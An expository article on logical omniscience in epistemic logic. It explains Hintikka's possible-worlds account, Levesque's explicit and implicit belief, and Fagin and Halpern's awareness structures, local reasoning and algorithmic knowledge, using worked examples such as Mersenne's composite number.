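# Knowledge as Awareness in Epistemic Logic: The Fagin–Halpern Framework, Intuitionistic Knowledge and Understanding

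## Why do agents in standard epistemic logic know everything that follows from what they know?

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic about knowledge and belief. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists use it to write "the agent knows that φ" as the formula Kφ, where the agent is whoever has the knowledge. They also use it to ask which principles such formulas obey, such as whether knowledge implies truth, or whether someone who knows something also knows that they know it. Georg Henrik von Wright began the formal study in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka gave it its lasting form in his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), where he explained knowledge using possible worlds.

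On Hintikka's explanation, an agent who knows some statements also knows every statement that follows from them, however long the proof, and every logical truth. Logicians call this logical omniscience, and no person has it. In 1985 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed avoiding it by requiring that an agent also be aware of a statement in order to know it explicitly. The standard theory gives K a classical reading, on which every statement is true or false at a world, whether or not anyone could prove it. Intuitionists, who hold that a statement is true if there is a proof of it, read K differently.

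### Worlds, accessibility and the clause for K

Formulas are built from atomic statements, or atoms, written p, q and so on. An atom stands for a whole sentence, such as "there is a hen in the yard", and the logic does not represent that sentence's inner structure. The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) join atoms into longer formulas. K can stand in front of any formula, including one that already contains K, so KKp is a formula too.

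A possible world is one way things might be, and it fixes the truth or falsity of every atom. The connectives then work as in ordinary logic: ¬φ is true at a world when φ is false there, φ ∧ ψ when both parts are true there, and φ → ψ unless φ is true and ψ false. What brings in the agent is the accessibility relation R. To write wRw′ is to say that the agent's information at w does not rule out w′. The clause for knowledge is then:

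Kφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world w′ such that wRw′.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the clause with Zoe, who cannot see her yard but has sharp ears. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. Let p be "there is a hen in the yard" and q "there is a dog in the yard". If the dog only comes in when the hen is there (an assumption added here to keep the model small), there are three possible worlds.

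| World | Hen (p) | Dog (q) | Worlds Zoe cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | w1, w2 |
| w2 | yes | no | w1, w2 |
| w3 | no | no | w3 |

Suppose w2 is the actual world. Zoe cannot rule out w1 or w2, and p is true at both, so Kp is true at w2, which means she knows there is a hen. She does not know whether there is a dog, because q is true at w1 and false at w2. She also knows that she knows there is a hen, because Kp is true at both worlds.

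In w3, the yard is silent and Zoe considers only w3 itself possible, so K¬p and K¬q are both true there. A real Zoe would notice that there is no clucking, infer that there is no hen, and from that infer that there is no dog. Nothing in the model represents these inferences. K¬q is true at w3 just because q is false at every world she considers possible, so she would "know" ¬q even if inferring it took a thousand pages.

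In this model every world is accessible from itself, accessibility runs both ways between any two worlds it connects, and whatever Zoe can reach in two steps she can reach in one. Under those conditions K obeys a logic called S5, with three characteristic principles:

- **Truth:** Kφ → φ. What an agent knows is true.
- **Positive introspection:** Kφ → KKφ. An agent who knows something knows that it knows it.
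- **Negative introspection:** ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ. An agent who does not know something knows that it does not.

Philosophers have argued mostly about introspection, but logical omniscience does not depend on which introspection principles hold. Hintikka accepted positive introspection and rejected negative introspection, because a better-informed state can be an alternative to a worse-informed one without the reverse holding, so accessibility need not be symmetric. Timothy Williamson rejects even positive introspection, arguing that our observations are slightly inexact.

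### Deriving omniscience from the clause

Suppose Kφ is true at w and ψ follows logically from φ, so that ψ is true at every possible world where φ is true.

1. By the clause for K, φ is true at every world accessible from w.
2. Each of these is a possible world, and ψ is true at any possible world where φ is. So ψ is true at each of them.
3. By the clause for K again, Kψ is true at w.

The same steps work for any number of premises. When there are none, the conclusion is a valid formula, which is true at all worlds and therefore at all accessible ones, so every agent knows it.

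The derivation assumes nothing about the agent's memory, skill or time, or about the accessibility relation R. Omniscience therefore remains even if we give up introspection and replace S5 with a weaker logic of the same family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with the distribution axiom, K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ), which holds in every model of this kind, whatever R is. Omniscience follows from this axiom and the rule that if φ is a theorem, so is Kφ, without any mention of worlds. If φ → ψ is a theorem, then so is K(φ → ψ), and by distribution an agent who knows φ also knows ψ.

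*Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics* (Klassen 2015) gives a simpler version that leaves little room for the agent's psychology. It does not separate knowledge from belief, and it represents an agent by a set of truth assignments, the ways the agent thinks the world could be. The agent believes whatever is true under all of them. Believing every statement in a set Γ then guarantees believing α exactly when Γ entails α in classical logic. The derivation above shows that entailment is sufficient. To see that it is necessary, suppose Γ does not entail α. Then some assignment makes all of Γ true and α false, and an agent whose set contains only that assignment believes everything in Γ but does not believe α.

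### Four forms of omniscience

"Logical omniscience" covers several conditions, and a repair may remove one and leave another. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven. Four of them do most of the work in later debates:

- **Knowledge of all valid formulas:** if φ is valid, the agent knows φ.
- **Closure under known implication:** an agent who knows φ and knows φ → ψ knows ψ.
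- **Closure under logical consequence:** an agent who knows every statement in a set Γ knows whatever Γ entails.
- **Closure under logical equivalence:** if φ and ψ are true at exactly the same worlds, an agent who knows one knows the other.

The rest of the list includes some modest-looking conditions that are still open to objection, such as the step from knowing φ to knowing φ ∨ ψ, where ψ can be any formula. Someone who knows that it is raining must also know that it is raining or that quarks have colour charge, even if they have never heard of a quark.

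Closure under logical consequence, stated for whole sets of premises, implies all the other closure properties. Jago states it for one premise at a time and still ranks it above the rest, which is not quite right. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) contains a counterexample in its discussion of neighbourhood semantics, an older alternative due to Richard Montague and Dana Scott. In this semantics the agent has a collection of propositions, each a set of worlds, whereas Hintikka's agent has a single set of worlds. On the "loose" version, the agent believes whatever follows from any one proposition in the collection. An agent with p and p → q as separate propositions believes everything that either one entails, including all tautologies, but it does not believe q because it never combines the two.

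On the "strict" version, the agent believes only the propositions in its collection, so it can believe a premise without believing what follows from that premise alone. Its beliefs are still closed under equivalence, because two sentences true at the same worlds express the same proposition. An agent who believes one tautology therefore believes them all. Any account that describes knowledge purely in terms of sets of possible worlds has this kind of closure. To let an agent know one of two equivalent sentences without the other, an account has to include either the sentences themselves or worlds where the laws of logic fail.

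### Knowing the rules of arithmetic

*Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (Parikh 2007) gives the standard example of an embarrassing consequence. In standard epistemic logic, a person who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a short list of rules for the whole numbers, would know all of its theorems.

In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne included 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, in a list of primes. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. That the number is composite follows from the rules of multiplication, which Mersenne knew. It is composite at every possible world where those rules hold, so by the clause for K, Mersenne knew that it was composite, even though he believed it was prime.

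Parikh finds it unsatisfying to reply that the answer was in some sense already contained in what Mersenne knew, because this leaves no room for learning anything by deduction. He traces the idea to Plato's *Meno*. Jago makes the same complaint with Fermat's Last Theorem, because it is hard to say that mathematicians learned nothing from the first proof.

### Hintikka's replies

Early in *Knowledge and Belief*, Hintikka called it "clearly inadmissible" to infer that someone knows q just because q follows from something they know, since they may fail to see that it follows. He kept his rules but reinterpreted them as rules about which statements are defensible. If p entails q, he said, then "I know that p, but I don't know whether q" may well be true, but it is indefensible. Some argument that the speaker would accept leads from p to q, and after hearing it the speaker could not reasonably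 stand by the statement.

Jago criticizes this explanation by asking which arguments an agent would in fact accept. Some sentences are too long for anyone to parse, so no argument for them would persuade anybody, yet in Hintikka's logic the agent knows them. An intuitionist would reject some classically valid arguments. Conversely, nearly everyone immediately accepts that nothing is both red all over and green all over, but this is not a theorem of Hintikka's logic. Requiring only that a proof of q from p exists would remove all these cases, but then "indefensible" just means that q is provable from p, which cannot explain why knowing p should bring knowledge of q. Roderick Chisholm had already noticed this circularity, and Max Hocutt concluded that what remained was ordinary logic applied to the contents of knowledge claims. Defensibility does seem to fail as an explanation of the rules,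 though it keeps some force as a norm for people who have been shown the proof.

According to Klassen and colleagues, the same book also suggests reading Kφ as "φ follows from what the agent knows", though Hintikka did not favour this reading. Omniscience is then correct, because whatever follows from the consequences of one's knowledge is itself a consequence of one's knowledge. For example, it did follow from what Mersenne knew that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite. But K no longer describes what Mersenne knew, and that still needs a logic, as the computer scientist Moshe Vardi pointed out. In 1984 Hector Levesque adopted this reading under the name "implicit belief", with a separate logic for explicit belief.

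By 1975 Hintikka had changed his mind about where the fault lay. Jago sets out the puzzle as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. An agent knows what is true at all the worlds open to it.
2. Agents sometimes fail to know consequences of what they know.
3. A logical truth is a sentence true at every possible world.
4. Every world open to an agent is logically possible.

Hintikka now gave up the last of these. People who cannot follow every consequence of what they know must consider some options that look possible but hide a contradiction. He described such worlds by comparing the evaluation of "every" and "some" to drawing individuals from an urn. In an ordinary world the urn's contents stay the same from draw to draw, while in an "impossible possible world" they change, but only after so many draws that an agent working with simpler sentences never notices. This gives a principled explanation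 of why agents miss consequences that depend on deeply nested quantifiers. But formulas without quantifiers involve no draws, and their connectives behave as before, so agents still know every propositional tautology and the problem that arose for Zoe remains unsolved.

### Can one defend the idealisation?

Another option is to accept omniscience as a simplification. Physicists learn a good deal about motion while ignoring friction, and game theorists have reasons to study players who reason perfectly. Jago grants that the assumption is harmless for some applications.

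Robert Stalnaker, in a 1991 paper that Klassen and colleagues quote, denied that assuming deductive omniscience could be harmless in general. A deductively omniscient agent already has every answer that computation could give, so it makes no sense to describe it as inferring, searching or calculating. Yet these activities are a large part of being rational, and Stalnaker found it hard to see "what a logic of knowledge could be for" if such a logic could safely ignore them.

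Cryptography supports Stalnaker's point. Some ciphers are secure only because an eavesdropper who sees a large public number cannot find its factors. The factors follow from the number and the rules of arithmetic, so an eavesdropper in a standard model who knows both also knows the factors and can break the cipher without computing anything. The simplification removes the difficulty of factoring, which is what one wanted to study. The comparison with friction is poor because a physicist who ignores friction can add it back as another force, whereas the clause for K has no place to add effort.

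Wolfgang Schwarz raised the same difficulty in 2026 for Bayesianism, which represents degrees of belief as probabilities and likewise treats all of an agent's information as instantly accessible. Schwarz would like a model that drops this assumption without relying on a particular account of how minds work, especially one in which agents store information as sentences, but he is not sure there is one. Closure under equivalence gives some reason for this doubt, because the most direct way to avoid that closure is to bring in sentences.

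## How did Fagin and Halpern make room for unnoticed consequences?

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, used worlds where the laws of logic fail. He wanted a notion of belief suited to knowledge bases, the stores of statements that a computer program uses to answer questions. He criticized both Hintikka's account and newer ones that represent an agent by a list of sentences. A year later, Fagin and Halpern started from Levesque's logic and eventually brought sentences back, alongside ordinary possible worlds.

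### Levesque's situations

Levesque's logic has two belief operators. Bφ means that the agent explicitly believes φ, and Lφ means that the agent implicitly believes φ. The agent's implicit beliefs include everything that would have to be true if its explicit beliefs were true.

Where Hintikka has possible worlds, Levesque has situations. A situation can make an atom true, false, neither or both. It is partial if some atom has neither value, and incoherent if some atom has both. Bφ is true when φ is true in every situation the agent considers possible. For Lφ only ordinary worlds compatible with those situations count, and there every atom has exactly one value. Explicit belief can therefore fall short of logic in ways that implicit belief cannot:

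- **Believing p and p → q but not q.** The formula p → q is shorthand for ¬p ∨ q. Suppose the agent considers a single situation possible, where p is both true and false and q is not true. Then p is true there, and so is ¬p ∨ q, because ¬p is true. But q is not.
- **Not believing p ∨ ¬p.** This happens if the agent considers a partial situation possible in which p is neither true nor false.
- **Believing p ∧ ¬p.** This happens if p is both true and false in every situation the agent considers possible.

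Logicians call a formula satisfiable if it is true somewhere in some model, and valid if it is true everywhere in every model. All three descriptions are satisfiable in Levesque's logic, and none of them is satisfiable in Hintikka's logic of knowledge.

But the explanation of the first case is odd. People often fail to put two beliefs together, and it seems wrong to say that they are always entertaining a contradiction when this happens. Levesque's logic has no other way to describe them. In the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) prove for a closely related logic that anyone who believes φ and φ → ψ also believes "ψ, or else φ ∧ ¬φ". An agent that rules out contradictions will therefore always conclude ψ.

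The second case also has a limit. If an agent believes p ∨ ¬p for each atom p in a tautology, then every atom in it has at least one truth value in every situation the agent considers. That is enough to make the tautology true in those situations, so the agent believes it, however long it is. In *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning*, which many catalogues and authors date to 1988, Fagin and Halpern suggest reading B(p ∨ ¬p) as "the agent is aware of p". On that reading, Levesque's agent fails to believe a tautology only if the agent is unaware of some atom in it.

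Some inferences remain automatic. A clause is a disjunction of atoms and negated atoms. Levesque showed that, for two conjunctions of clauses, believing the first guarantees believing the second exactly when every clause of the second contains a clause of the first. A program can check this condition quickly, which is valuable for a knowledge base. But the clause p ∨ q contains the clause p, so someone who believes that it is raining also believes that it is raining or quarks have colour charge.

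Levesque's logic also has only one agent and does not allow one B inside another. It can express Zoe's beliefs about her hen, but not her beliefs about her neighbour's beliefs or her own.

### Restricting awareness to atoms

Fagin and Halpern (1985) presented three logics in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The full version (Fagin and Halpern, 1987) appeared under the same title in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

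The first of these logics extends Levesque's to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. It replaces his situations with ordinary worlds, where every atom is either true or false. At each world, each agent has a set of atoms it is aware of, and when we evaluate what the agent believes, any atom outside this set counts as neither true nor false. This reproduces the effect of partial situations without allowing incoherent ones.

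An agent can still fail to believe p ∨ ¬p, by being unaware of p, and it can no longer believe p ∧ ¬p. But its beliefs are again closed under known implication. If the agent believes p and ¬p ∨ q, then both are true at every world it considers possible. Since no formula is both true and false at a world, ¬p is not true at any of these worlds, so q must be true at all of them. The agent therefore believes q.

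This logic suits someone who lacks a concept, but not Mersenne, who had every concept he needed to see that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite and lacked only the calculation. Fagin and Halpern concluded that restricting awareness to atoms was not enough to model reasoning with limited resources. In their second logic, the logic of general awareness, an agent can be aware of some formulas and unaware of others built from the same atoms.

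### Awareness structures

A model for this logic, called an awareness structure, has four parts. For one agent they are:

- a set W of possible worlds;
- a valuation V, which makes each atom true or false at each world;
- an accessibility relation R, where wRw′ means that at w the agent considers w′ possible;
- an awareness function 𝒜, which gives each world w a set of formulas 𝒜(w), the agent's awareness set at w.

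The first three form a standard model like the one used for Zoe. The awareness set can be any set of formulas. It can contain φ without ¬φ, or p ∨ q without q ∨ p, and it can be empty.

Atoms get their truth values from V, and ¬ and ∧ work as before. The remaining clauses are:

- Lφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every w′ such that wRw′.
- Aφ is true at w if and only if φ is in 𝒜(w).
- Xφ is true at w if and only if Lφ and Aφ are both true at w.

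L is Hintikka's K under another name, and it keeps all of K's properties, including omniscience. What is new is explicit knowledge, X, and its clause makes the following formula valid:

Xφ ↔ Lφ ∧ Aφ

Fagin and Halpern define belief the same way, with B in place of X, but R need not include the actual world among the worlds the agent considers possible. If there are several agents, each has its own accessibility relation and awareness function, and each operator has a subscript for its agent.

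The textbook motivates the definition with an example. Someone in the early 1990s who had never heard of a SIMM, a kind of memory module, would have been puzzled if asked whether they knew that the price of SIMMs was falling. It seems that one needs the concept of a SIMM before one can know anything about SIMMs. But the formal definition does not require awareness to mean having the concept. Aφ could also mean that the agent can work out whether φ is true within a certain time, and each reading suggests its own conditions on awareness sets.

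### A model with one world

Let w be the only world, accessible from itself, with p and q both true there. Let the awareness set be {p, p → q}.

1. p, p → q and q are all true at w, the only accessible world, so Lp, L(p → q) and Lq are true.
2. p and p → q are in the awareness set, so Ap and A(p → q) are true. q is not in it, so Aq is false.
3. Therefore Xp and X(p → q) are true, and Xq is false.

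The agent explicitly knows both premises but not the conclusion. The model contains no incoherent situation, and the agent has no false or contradictory beliefs. However, the model depends on the awareness set containing p → q but not its part q. If an agent who was aware of a formula were always aware of its parts, explicit knowledge would again be closed under known implication.

If the awareness set at the same world is instead {p ∧ q}, then X(p ∧ q) is true and X(q ∧ p) is false. The formulas p ∧ q and q ∧ p are true at exactly the same worlds, so no condition on R could account for this difference.

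Order matters to anyone who processes a formula step by step, which is a reason to distinguish p ∧ q from q ∧ p. Fagin and colleagues describe a program that takes the left half of a disjunction first. Given φ ∨ ψ, it quickly finds that φ is true and stops, but given ψ ∨ φ, it gets stuck on ψ. They also invite the reader to multiply 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 9, and then by 0, which is easier if the 0 comes first. In the handbook chapter *Awareness*, Schipper (2014) suggests an application to search results, since people usually stop reading at the first satisfactory one and remain unaware of better ones further down, but notes that nobody had yet developed such an application.

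The one-world model is a counterexample to each of the four main forms of omniscience. Every formula in the table is true at w, so the agent explicitly knows exactly the formulas in its awareness set.

| Form of omniscience | Awareness set | What the agent fails to know explicitly |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of all valid formulas | {p} | p ∨ ¬p |
| Closure under known implication | {p, p → q} | q |
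| Closure under logical consequence | {p, q} | p ∧ q |
| Closure under logical equivalence | {p ∧ q} | q ∧ p |

The step from "it is raining" to "it is raining or quarks have colour charge" fails too, since an awareness set can contain p without p ∨ q.

However, each kind of omniscience returns once the agent is aware of the conclusion. Suppose it explicitly knows every formula in Γ, and Γ entails φ. It implicitly knows everything in Γ, so by the derivation for Hintikka's K it implicitly knows φ. If it is also aware of φ, it explicitly knows φ. The corresponding principle for known implication is:

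(Xφ ∧ X(φ → ψ) ∧ Aψ) → Xψ

Likewise, an agent explicitly knows every valid formula it is aware of, and an agent aware of all formulas is fully omniscient. So an agent fails to explicitly know a consequence of what it explicitly knows only when that consequence is missing from its awareness set. This is a good explanation if we can say independently what puts a formula in the set. Critics of the definition have pressed the point that it is less convincing if "aware" just means whatever is missing when someone fails to draw a conclusion.

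### Knowledge about knowledge

Because A and X can appear inside other formulas, the logic can describe what agents know about each other's awareness. In Schipper's example, a firm's shares are worth $100 each. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off each share but has never thought of a possible innovation that would add $20. A potential buyer is aware of the innovation but has never thought of the lawsuit.

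Let ℓ stand for "the lawsuit happens" and n for "the innovation happens". There are four worlds, one for each combination of truth values, and neither the owner nor the buyer can rule out any of them. At every world, the owner's awareness set contains only formulas about ℓ, and the buyer's contains only formulas about n.

The buyer is unaware of ℓ at all four worlds, so the owner and the buyer both implicitly know that the buyer is unaware of ℓ. This statement mentions ℓ but not n, so it can belong to the owner's awareness set, and then the owner knows it explicitly. The buyer cannot know it explicitly, because it mentions ℓ. Levesque's logic has only one agent and no beliefs about beliefs, so it could not express any of this.

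Arbitrary awareness sets also allow a strange kind of self-knowledge, in which an agent explicitly knows p ∧ ¬Xp, "p is true and I do not explicitly know it". This happens in the one-world model if that formula is the only one in the awareness set. Since p is not in the set, Xp is false, so p ∧ ¬Xp is true at the only world and the agent implicitly knows it. Because the agent is also aware of it, the agent explicitly knows it. In Hintikka's logic nobody can know "p is true and I do not know it", because knowing the conjunction would mean knowing p. Fagin and colleagues point out that one can exclude this case by requiring an agent who is aware of a conjunction to be aware of both halves.

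Introspection can also fail because the agent's awareness set differs between worlds it cannot tell apart. Suppose p is true at two such worlds, w1 and w2, and the awareness set is {p, Xp} at w1 and empty at w2. At w1 the agent explicitly knows p and is aware of the formula Xp. But Xp is false at w2, which the agent considers possible, so it does not explicitly know that it knows p. This happens even though the accessibility relation meets all the conditions for S5, which guarantee introspection in standard epistemic logic.

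### Contradictory beliefs and frames of mind

Mersenne failed to notice that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, and he also believed it was prime, which contradicts rules he accepted. Let r be the conjunction of the relevant rules of multiplication and c the statement that the number is composite, so that c is true at every world where r is. Leaving c out of Mersenne's awareness set correctly prevents him from explicitly believing it. But he can explicitly believe both r and ¬c only if both are true at every world he considers possible. There is no world where both are true, so he would have to consider no world possible.

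Halpern and Pucella show in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that allowing this degenerate case lets an awareness structure represent any set of beliefs, even a contradictory one. If an agent considers no world possible, then Lφ is true for every φ, because φ fails at no world the agent considers possible. The agent's explicit beliefs are then exactly the formulas in its awareness set, and the possible worlds add nothing to the description. If the agent has to consider at least one world possible, its explicit beliefs must all be true at that world, so they must be consistent.

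Wansing (1990), in *A General Possible Worlds Framework for Reasoning about Knowledge and Belief*, proved that for every model of Levesque's logic and of Fagin and Halpern's three logics there is a model with non-normal worlds, where the laws of logic can fail, in which the same formulas are valid. Fagin and colleagues showed that one can also translate in the other direction, from impossible worlds to awareness sets. The choice between awareness sets and impossible worlds therefore affects how one explains unnoticed consequences more than what one can represent. But Halpern and Pucella showed that the approaches are no longer equally expressive when agents must consider some ordinary world possible, as they must once probabilities are added.

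Fagin and Halpern's third logic, the logic of local reasoning, deals with contradictory beliefs directly. It assumes that people's beliefs come in clusters that do not interact. A politician may believe in a balanced budget when thinking about debt, and in much higher spending when thinking about public services. Some physicists work with both quantum theory and general relativity, though they suspect the two are incompatible.

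In place of a single set of worlds that the agent considers possible, each world w comes with a nonempty collection of sets, and each set in the collection is itself nonempty. Fagin and Halpern call these sets frames of mind. Belief then has this clause:

Bφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world in at least one of the agent's frames of mind at w.

Suppose an agent has two frames of mind, one containing only a world where p is true and the other only a world where p is false. Then Bp and B¬p are both true. B(p ∧ ¬p) is false, because it requires a frame of mind in which p ∧ ¬p is true at every world, and p ∧ ¬p is true at no world. Closure under known implication fails for a similar reason. The agent may believe p in one frame of mind and p → q in another, without having one in which it believes both.

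Formally, local reasoning works like the "loose" version of neighbourhood semantics and has the same weakness. The agent reasons perfectly within each frame of mind, so it believes every valid formula and every consequence of any single belief. Mersenne can believe r in one frame and ¬c in another, but he also believes c, because c is true throughout the frame in which he believes r. To describe him properly, we would have to spread the rules of multiplication over several frames or add an awareness set that lacks c. Neither is entirely natural, since someone who denies that a number is composite has evidently thought about whether it is.

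Implicit belief in this logic comes from pooling the agent's frames, so Lφ is true if φ is true at every world that belongs to all of them. In the example with two frames, no world belongs to both, so the agent implicitly believes everything, including contradictions. This reasonably describes someone who would find their beliefs inconsistent if they compared them.

Fagin and colleagues also describe "narrow-minded" agents, who believe in each frame of mind that it is the only one they have. Such an agent can believe both φ and ¬φ while also believing that it never does this. It also believes that it is a perfect reasoner, because it reasons perfectly within each frame.

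### Learning and forgetting

The models so far are static. Fagin and Halpern also showed how to add time, which could be used to model how agents acquire and forget knowledge. In the textbook's version, an agent has an awareness set at each moment of each possible course of events.

In the one-world model, the agent begins with the awareness set {p, p → q} and does not explicitly know q. If q enters the set at the next moment, Xq becomes true. The agent has ruled out no possibilities, since it already considered only one world possible, and Lq was true all along. Parikh complained that the standard account leaves out learning by deduction. This framework can represent such learning, though not the deduction itself. If p later drops out of the set, the agent stops explicitly knowing p but still knows it implicitly. That differs from losing information, which would mean considering more worlds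 possible.

If an agent never loses information and its awareness only grows, eventually covering every formula, the agent approaches what Fagin and colleagues call eventual logical omniscience. At any given moment, there may still be consequences it has not noticed.

They also use time to describe how people react to finding a contradiction in their beliefs. With ○ for "at the next moment", and X for explicit beliefs that may come from different frames of mind, the principle is:

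(Xφ ∧ X¬φ ∧ A(Xφ ∧ X¬φ)) → ○¬(Xφ ∧ X¬φ)

An agent that is aware of having contradictory beliefs will have given up at least one of them by the next moment, but it can keep them if it is unaware of the contradiction. The principle doesn't specify which belief the agent gives up, and it holds only for agents that promptly resolve the contradictions they are aware of.

### Axioms and decision procedures

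Fagin and Halpern gave complete sets of axioms and decision procedures for their logics. A set of axioms and rules is sound if it proves only valid formulas, and complete if it proves all of them. A decision procedure determines in a finite number of steps whether any given formula is valid.

The axiom system for general awareness is simple. It adds Xφ ↔ Lφ ∧ Aφ to the basic logic of L, which consists of the propositional tautologies, the distribution axiom with L in place of K, and two rules. The first rule is that ψ follows from φ and φ → ψ, and the second is that if φ is a theorem, so is Lφ. Halpern and Rêgo (2018), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, state that the system remains sound and complete when any combination of the axioms for truth, positive introspection and negative introspection for L is added, provided that R meets the matching conditions.

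The system has no axiom for A because nothing restricts the awareness set. A formula Aφ behaves like a new atom whose truth value one can choose freely at each world, so adding awareness does not make the logic harder to decide. Checking validity is PSPACE-complete, as it is for the basic logic of L alone. A computer can do it with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, and no problem solvable within such limits is essentially harder.

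The logic of local reasoning needs only the tautologies and three rules. One may infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ, Bφ from φ, and Bφ → Bψ from φ → ψ. The last two rules are the kinds of omniscience that this logic keeps. Checking whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, even with many agents, so it is no harder than PSPACE-complete problems and probably easier. The problem is in NP because the logic drops the step from Bφ and Bψ to B(φ ∧ ψ).

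These are good technical results, but Fagin and colleagues admit that the axioms for general awareness give little insight into explicit knowledge. Halpern and Pucella make this precise for a language that has X but not L or A. If we allow an agent to consider no world possible, the only valid formulas are those that are propositional tautologies when each Xφ is treated as an atom. Laws of explicit knowledge therefore have to come from restrictions on R or on the awareness sets.

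Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, obtain such restrictions by computing an agent's awareness from its belief base, the set of formulas it explicitly believes. They translate their logic into Fagin and Halpern's logic of general awareness, with only a polynomial increase in the length of formulas, and use the translation to show that checking satisfiability is again PSPACE-complete.

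## What does it mean to be aware of a statement?

Fagin and Halpern left awareness sets unrestricted because the right restrictions depend on what "aware" means. They suggested reading Aφ as "the agent is familiar with everything φ mentions", "the agent can figure out whether φ is true" or "the agent can compute whether φ is true within time T". Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, finds that they also used the word for what someone is consciously attending to and for what someone has taken into account in deliberating. Elliott complains that the term's meaning has not become much clearer since.

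The meaning we give to "aware" determines which failures of knowledge the framework explains. The person who had never heard of a SIMM lacked the concept, whereas Mersenne had not done the necessary calculation. It is hard to find one meaning of "aware" that fits both cases.

### Having the concepts

On one reading, a person is aware of a statement if they have the concepts needed to represent its content. Elliott gives the example of Iggy, whose tribe has had no outside contact for hundreds of years. Iggy lacks the concepts needed to think that eastern grey kangaroos live as far north as the Cape York Peninsula, so he does not believe it, doubt it or suspend judgement about it.

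The matching condition is awareness generated by atoms:

Aφ is true if and only if Ap is true for every atom p in φ.

An agent's awareness set then contains exactly the formulas built from some set of atoms, which we can think of as the agent's vocabulary. An agent aware of p ∧ q is also aware of q ∧ p, and of p and q separately. Economists have mostly worked with this kind of unawareness. According to Schipper, they want to model people who cannot conceive of some events but make no mistakes about those they can, whereas computer scientists have been more flexible about what counts as awareness. Halpern and Pucella report that one can essentially recover all the standard economic models from awareness structures that meet this condition.

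The condition idealises what agents can think about. As Schipper points out, someone may be able to think about each of fifty atoms without being able to think about a complicated formula that joins them all. Elliott accepts this consequence, so Iggy counts as aware of a nearly endless sentence of the form "Iggy believes that Jiggy believes that Iggy believes …", even if thinking it would take more neurons than fit in a human head. "Able to entertain" a statement therefore means able to think about its parts, even if the agent may never manage to put them together.

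If thoughts were like sentences in an inner language, an agent could have the concepts for p but lack the word for "not", and so be unable to think ¬p. Elliott replies that mental representation may be more like a map. A map that can show Sydney on the coast can also show it inland, without any symbol for "not", and a map that shows two things automatically shows both together.

The formal condition contains two further idealisations. First, the operators for knowledge and awareness do not count as atoms, so an agent that is aware of p is also aware of "Jiggy knows that p", even if it has never heard of Jiggy. Second, an atom stands for a whole sentence, so the logic cannot represent the fact that anyone with the concepts for "there is a hen in the yard" and "there is a dog in the house" also has the concepts for "there is a dog in the yard".

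### Perfect reasoning within a vocabulary

In any awareness structure, an agent who explicitly knows φ and φ → ψ also explicitly knows ψ, provided that it is aware of ψ. This condition always holds when atoms generate awareness, because an agent who explicitly knows φ → ψ must be aware of every atom in that formula, including those in ψ, and so of ψ itself. Explicit knowledge is then closed under known implication.

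For the same reason, the agent knows every tautology in its own vocabulary and every consequence, in that vocabulary, of what it explicitly knows.

The agent still cannot know anything that mentions an atom outside its vocabulary. Someone who knows that it is raining but has never heard of quarks does not know that either it is raining or quarks have colour charge, which seems the right result for the right reason. Closure under logical equivalence also fails, but only because equivalent formulas can contain different atoms. An agent who is aware of p but not q can know p without knowing p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q), even though the two formulas are true at exactly the same worlds.

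Even some of these failures are open to doubt. A person who has never heard of a SIMM could still reason that, whatever a SIMM is, its price either is or is not falling. *Knowledge, awareness, and bisimulation* (van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues, 2013) calls this speculative knowledge and defines it so that every agent knows p ∨ ¬p, whether or not it is aware of p.

They describe their agents as fully rational within the limits of their awareness. Mersenne had the concepts needed to be aware of the statement that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, so this reading wrongly implies that he knew it explicitly. The reading explains ignorance due to missing concepts very well, but it cannot explain ignorance due to a missed deduction.

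### Working out the answer

For Mersenne we need one of the computational readings. A natural one is "able to figure out whether φ is true", which suggests quite different conditions on awareness sets. An agent that can settle φ can also settle ¬φ by reversing the answer. But it can settle p ∨ ¬p without being able to settle p, and it can settle p ∧ q by finding that p is false, even if it can't settle q. So awareness of a formula no longer implies awareness of its atoms, and the proof above fails.

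The word "able" is the weak point of this reading. Given unlimited time, Mersenne could have figured out that his number was composite by trying divisors. With a time limit T he could not, but then an agent can fail to know any consequence that takes too long to reach, even one in its own vocabulary. Raising T can only add formulas to the awareness set. For a fixed T, the agent may have time to settle either φ or ψ but not both, so the set may contain φ and ψ without φ ∧ ψ.

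In *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), Halpern, Moses and Vardi made this kind of reading precise. They noticed that it is not enough for a suitable algorithm to exist. Suppose one program always outputs "Yes" and another always outputs "No". For any question about whether an agent knows φ, one of the two gives the right answer, and the agent could run either. But we would not say that the agent can work out the answer, because it does not know which program to use. They therefore include in the agent's state both its data, which are its information about the world, and the algorithm it uses to process that information.

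Given a formula φ and the agent's data, the algorithm outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". "Yes" means that the agent knows φ, "No" that it does not know φ (which is different from φ being false), and "?" that the algorithm could not tell. The definition of explicit knowledge is then:

Xφ is true if and only if the agent's algorithm outputs "Yes" for φ.

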